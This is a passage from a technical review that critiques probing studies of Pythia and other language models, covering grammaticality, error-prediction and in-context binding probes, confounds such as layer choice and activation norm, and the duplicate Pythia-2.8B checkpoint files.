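| Checkpoint alignment | finished models from five families with different training text | finished Pythia models, plus two of equal width at the same ten steps | five Pythia sizes, with 7 to 14 distinct checkpoints each |
| Tokens | final punctuation mark, several tokenizers | every token of Wikipedia text, one tokenizer within Pythia | last token of the question, one tokenizer within Pythia |
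| Layer choice | last layer of every model | best layer, from a two-stage search | fixed middle layer |
| Examples per dimension | 12.5 (Pythia-14M) to 0.3 (Pythia-12B) | 350 at every Pythia size | about 0.24 in a side test, no figure for the main sweep |
| Scaling | centered by token; the probe ignores overall size | no rescaling, one learning rate | penalty chosen by cross-validation |
| Baseline | probes fitted to shuffled labels | untrained probes and shuffled labels, no untrained networks | 1 in 6, the chance of naming one of the tasks in the prompt |
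| Score | share of 67 test sets on which the probe succeeds | rank correlation with the model's error, after removing confidence and activation norm | accuracy |
| Uncertainty | 100 random draws of training sentences | seven probe seeds | rank-correlation tests across checkpoints |

### Grammaticality in 25 models

Li and Kim fitted their mass-mean probes on 1,600 sentences from LI-Adger, a collection of examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook. They then tested them on the 67 sets of a different benchmark, BLiMP. The activations came from the last layer, at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. From each activation they subtracted the average over all activations of the same token, so that a period and a question mark would not look different just because they are different tokens. (The per-token centering in the earlier table of normalizations is a separate operation,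 which subtracts the average of a vector's own coordinates.)

The probe succeeded on 9 of the 67 sets (13.4%) for Pythia-14M and on 63 (94.0%) for Qwen3-14B. Leaving out Pythia-14M would shrink that range by a third, since the probe succeeded on at least 27 sets for every other model. According to Pythia Paths, the public Pythia-14M repository held a model trained on de-duplicated text until late February 2026, so the lowest score may come from a model trained on different text from the other Pythia sizes.

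Hidden width is unlikely to explain the trend because greater width would lower the larger models' scores. If the two classes were equally separable in every model, with their centers one standard deviation apart, the round-cloud formula predicts that the probe would score about 67% on Pythia-14M, which has a width of 128, and 55% on Pythia-12B. Li and Kim instead found higher scores in larger models. They also tested on a different benchmark, so a wide probe would gain little from memorizing words in the training sentences.

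They also checked whether the probes relied on simpler cues. For 40 of the test sets, annotations mark the word where a sentence becomes ungrammatical. Probes on the token just before that word stayed within three points of the shuffled-label null, as expected, because neither sentence of the pair contains an error by that point. To test whether the probe had only learned which sentences are improbable, they fitted it on ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth and grammatical ones from the least probable fifth. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

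The weakest part of the design is the choice of layer. In Wu and Wei's tests, using the last layer reduced probe performance much more for the smallest Qwen2.5 model than for the largest, and Li and Kim's results are consistent with the same bias. Li and Kim scored sentence pairs by comparing either the probe's outputs or the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The probe did up to 13.4 points worse than the probabilities in small models and up to 6.9 points better in large ones. The small models therefore distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than a last-layer probe suggests.

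Model family is another uncontrolled difference. When Li and Kim fitted probes on one BLiMP set and tested them on others, model size explained 59% of the variance between models in how often the probes succeeded. The probes succeeded most often on Llama-3.1-8B, which is smaller than both Qwen3-14B and Pythia-12B. Plotting success rate against size for only the nine Pythia models would remove the family differences, and the required activations already exist.

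The success score can also exaggerate small improvements. A probe succeeds if it beats the null by five points, so a model that improves from 54% to 56% on many sets gains many successes. The 100 runs measure the variation due to the choice of training sentences but not the choice of test sets. If we treat the 67 sets as a sample of grammatical phenomena, a share of successes near 50% has a standard error of about six points, which is too large to separate neighboring models in the ranking.

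The strongest claim the study still supports is that one direction, fitted on a mixture of grammatical errors, works for more kinds of error in larger models when it is read at the last layer. Hidden width and sentence probability probably did not produce that trend. The study does not show how steep the trend would be within one model family or at each model's best layer.

### Removing confidence from an error probe

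A probe that predicts a language model's errors can score well just by detecting that the model is unsure, which is already visible in its output probabilities. Carmichael removed this part of the signal in four steps:

1. For each token, compute the model's loss, its confidence (the highest probability it gives to any next token) and the norm (length) of the activation vector.
2. On the training tokens, fit a linear regression that predicts the loss from confidence and norm, and label a token 1 if its loss is higher than predicted.
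3. Train a linear probe on these labels.
4. On held-out tokens, convert the probe's outputs, the losses and the two controls to ranks. Regress the first two on the controls and correlate what is left over.

The result is a partial correlation. With a single control *c*, the correlation between probe output *s* and loss *l* becomes

(*r*_sl − *r*_sc *r*_lc) / √((1 − *r*_sc²)(1 − *r*_lc²)).

As an invented example, suppose a probe's output correlates at 0.5 with loss and −0.5 with confidence, and loss correlates at −0.6 with confidence. The partial correlation between the probe's output and loss, controlling for confidence, is then (0.5 − 0.3)/√(0.75 × 0.64) ≈ 0.29. In GPT-2 124M, Carmichael measured a drop from 0.514 to 0.289 after applying controls. Across 14 models, the controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%).

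| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen2.5 7B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Activation norm | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Confidence | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Both | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Both, plus entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Qwen2.5 7B scores higher than GPT-2 without controls and lower with them, so ranking models by raw probe score would put this pair in the wrong order. Nearly all of the change comes from controlling for confidence. Adding entropy as a control, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, takes Qwen2.5 7B from a score Carmichael calls healthy to one below the detection floor of 0.15. Pythia-410M scores low even without controls, so the controls did not create its gap to the other two models.

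### Observability across the Pythia sizes

The table gives the scores of the finished models after Carmichael controlled for confidence and norm. Attention heads are the parallel units in each layer that move information between tokens.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
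| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 |

The scores do not consistently rise or fall with model size. The rank correlation between size and score is about −0.4, and the second-smallest model has the highest score. The two low scores come from the only two models with 24 layers and 16 heads. A third run with the same number of layers and heads, a 1.4B model trained on de-duplicated text, scored 0.100. The low scores appear at every layer, so the choice of layer did not cause them.

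Carmichael tested whether the shared shape could be a coincidence. There are 28 ways to pick two models out of eight, and the pair with 24 layers and 16 heads gives the largest gap, so *p* = 1/28 ≈ 0.036. But this calculation assumes the pair was chosen in advance. Layer count, head count and width pick out four different pairs in this suite, and low scores in any of them would have seemed to have an architectural explanation. Allowing for all four raises *p* to 4/28, or about 0.14. The de-duplicated run is better evidence because it is a separate training run that gave nearly the same score.

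Even if shape does matter, the suite cannot show whether depth or head count is responsible, because no other Pythia size has 24 layers or 16 heads. Shape alone also doesn't determine the score. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, 32 heads and a width of 4,096, but Mistral scored 0.313 and Llama 0.093.

### The checkpoint trajectories

Carmichael also followed Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, which both have a width of 2,048, through ten checkpoints.

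| Step | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 2,000 | 0.288 | 0.231 |
| 4,000 | 0.226 | 0.254 |
| 8,000 | 0.242 | 0.156 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 | 0.246 | 0.106 |

The curves don't fit neatly with Carmichael's reading that both models form the signal early and that training then erases it in the 1.4B model. At step 16,000 both models score below the detection floor, and at step 64,000 both score above 0.21, the level Carmichael treats as healthy. Over the last tenth of training, Pythia-1B's score rose by 0.040, more than three times the standard deviation across probe seeds (0.012). The score is therefore still changing at the final checkpoint, and the variation across seeds does not capture that change. Van der Wal and colleagues released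 nine more training runs of Pythia-410M, and probing those would show how often a model of this shape ends up with a low score.

The early scores are also hard to interpret. Pythia-1B's observability peaked at step 256, when the model could barely predict text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, was 1,425 at that step and 20.6 at the end of training. Each checkpoint's labels come from its own errors, so the probes at steps 256 and 143,000 were trained on different labels. Carmichael gives no score for step 0 or for networks with random weights, so it is unclear how much of the early 0.3, if any, reflects training.

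*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* reports a defect in the checkpoints of Pythia-1B, the healthy comparison here. Carmichael's perplexities for this model fall steadily until the last two checkpoints and differ at all ten, so the files were at least not duplicates.

Two choices in the fitting leave room for other explanations. One is the number of tokens. In Carmichael's sweep on Qwen2.5 0.5B, the score stayed near the detection floor when there were fewer than 450 tokens per dimension. Pythia-410M is about as wide and had 350 per dimension, or 358,000 in total. Carmichael argues that the low-scoring models had plenty of data, but the supporting figures, over a million tokens each, are for two Llama models. Pythia-1.4B is less of a concern, because Pythia-1B had the same width and budget and scored well. Running the sweep on Pythia-410M would show whether too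 little data explains its low score.

Activation size is the other confound. Carmichael trained the probes on unscaled activations, using Adam with a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of passes. Fully trained probes should give nearly the same result from any starting point. On Qwen2.5 14B, however, four seeds scored near 0.185 and three near 0.251, which suggests that some probes stopped before they were fully trained. If so, activation size affects how close each probe gets to fully trained. Controlling for activation norm when computing the score does not correct for this, because the problem arises during fitting.

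The checks still support two findings: size does not predict this score among finished Pythia models, and three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads ended at about half the score of the next-lowest model. These findings are a good reason to distrust any probe trend drawn from two or three sizes. Testing the claim that architecture determines observability requires models that vary depth and head count separately.

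### In-context binding across Pythia

Ravulapalli and Chadha drew the six tasks in each prompt from a pool of 25. They compared the probe with a baseline of 1 in 6, which a probe could reach just by detecting which tasks appear in the prompt, rather than the 4% expected from random guessing over the whole pool. They read the same middle layer at every checkpoint, so a lucky search for a layer can't explain the results. They excluded an older sweep of their own from their evidence because it had chosen its best layer by test accuracy.

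| Model | Distinct checkpoints | Rank correlation of accuracy with step | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 9 | −0.24 | near 1 in 6 |
| Pythia-410M | 10 | +0.47 | near 1 in 6 |
| Pythia-1B | 14 | +0.89 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 7 | +1.00 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 7 | +0.96 | 0.65 to 0.71 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that every checkpoint scored higher than the one before it, however small the improvement. The significance test treats every ordering of the seven checkpoints as equally likely, which would give a *p*-value of 2/5,040, or 0.0004. But neighboring checkpoints of one run resemble each other, so any steady drift, including one in the shape of the activations, can produce a high correlation.

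The final accuracies appear to jump once rather than rise steadily with model size. The jump comes between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, where hidden width doubles, and the three larger models are nearly level. Scores in the Holmes benchmark jump at the same place. The difference between sizes can nearly disappear on simpler tasks. In *Lagged Coupling*, probes on four families of such tasks reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 by step 1,000 at every size from 160M to 12B.

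Scores differed more between implementations than between model sizes. The rise from 0.261 to 0.972 for Pythia-1.4B, quoted at the start, comes from a second implementation that shares no analysis code with the fixed-middle-layer sweep and picks its layer once on separate data. In the sweep, the same finished model scores about 0.7. Comparing scores across the two implementations could show a gap of more than 25 points between two equally good models.

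The second implementation also included Pythia-410M. For that model, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's own accuracy grew by 0.058 for each tenfold increase in training (95% interval −0.051 to 0.143), compared with 0.179 (0.126 to 0.279) for Pythia-1.4B. Only the larger model's growth is significant, but this doesn't show that the growth rates differ. Judging by the intervals, the difference of 0.12 is about 1.9 standard errors, which suggests that they may.

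It is also unclear how well the probe works on new wording. In a side test on the finished Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained and tested the probe on different prompt templates, reading the final layer. On the 193 test prompts that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the right task 14% of the time, about chance. In the second implementation, the probe was right on 95% of the model's errors. The side test had only 20 training examples per class and read a layer where binding is harder to decode, so the new wording may not be the cause of the low accuracy. Testing a middle-layer probe on new templates would show whether it is.

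### The duplicate Pythia-2.8B weights

Ravulapalli and Chadha left out Pythia-2.8B because of duplicate files. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* had already excluded the model in 2024 because of a possible mismatch between the checkpoints and the order of the training data. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* traces the problem through five successive releases of the model.

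In the current standard release, the file repeated at every step nearly matches the final checkpoint of the 2.8B model that EleutherAI meant to train on de-duplicated text. The release also includes a second version of the weights, split across several files. This version changes from step to step, but at each step it is a copy of the de-duplicated model's file. It would pass a check that all checkpoints in the release have distinct hashes, and the probe curve would look normal but describe the wrong model. A researcher has to compare hashes between the two releases to catch this.

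The mislabeled curve may still be close to the right one. The write-up describes two training runs restarted from the de-duplicated model's published step 0, one on the ordinary text and one on the de-duplicated text. The published weights were closer to the run on ordinary text, with a distance of 2.36 against 2.63 in the closest reproduction. The same test on Pythia-70M gave the opposite result, as expected for a model trained on the correct data. The write-up calls this evidence "convincing but not conclusive".

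The two oldest releases of the 2.8B model appear to come from a separate training run, though they have no visible faults. Older Pythia releases can also number steps differently. Pythia Paths notes that for three other sizes, the checkpoint labeled step 1,000 in the old release is optimizer step 500, because those runs used batches twice as large.

Li and Kim and Carmichael both used only the finished 2.8B model. The duplicated file is nearly a finished model, so their results for 2.8B are probably still valid. Ravulapalli and Chadha needed the intermediate checkpoints, so they were right to exclude the 2.8B model, but this leaves their curve with only five sizes and a gap between 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights.

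### Frozen and refitted probes after post-training

Ravulapalli and Chadha also probed models during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or trains it for particular tasks. In OLMo 2 7B, probe accuracy for binding rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after the first step, supervised fine-tuning on example answers. It stayed about the same after two further steps.

They compared frozen and refitted probes on a version of OLMo 3 7B during reinforcement learning with a reward for correct code. Accuracy started at 0.864. By the last checkpoint, it had fallen to 0.714 for the probe frozen at the start and to 0.792 for a probe refitted at each checkpoint, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. They report accuracy but not AUROC, so the frozen probe's extra loss could come from a shift or rescaling of the activations as well as from a rotation.

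The remaining decline of 0.072 may be a real loss of readable information, but the paper's evidence on this is mixed. The refitted probe's accuracy fell significantly in this comparison. In another measurement on the same training run, a refitted probe showed no detectable trend, although the model's own accuracy on prompts with ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510.

The results support the claim that binding became easier to read from a fixed middle layer during training in Pythia models with at least a billion weights, with no comparable change detectable in the two smaller models. The evidence for the rise within each larger model is stronger than the evidence for a difference between sizes, because width, depth and tokenizer stayed fixed within each model and cross-validation chose the penalty. This finding applies to the prompt wording on which the researchers fitted the probes.
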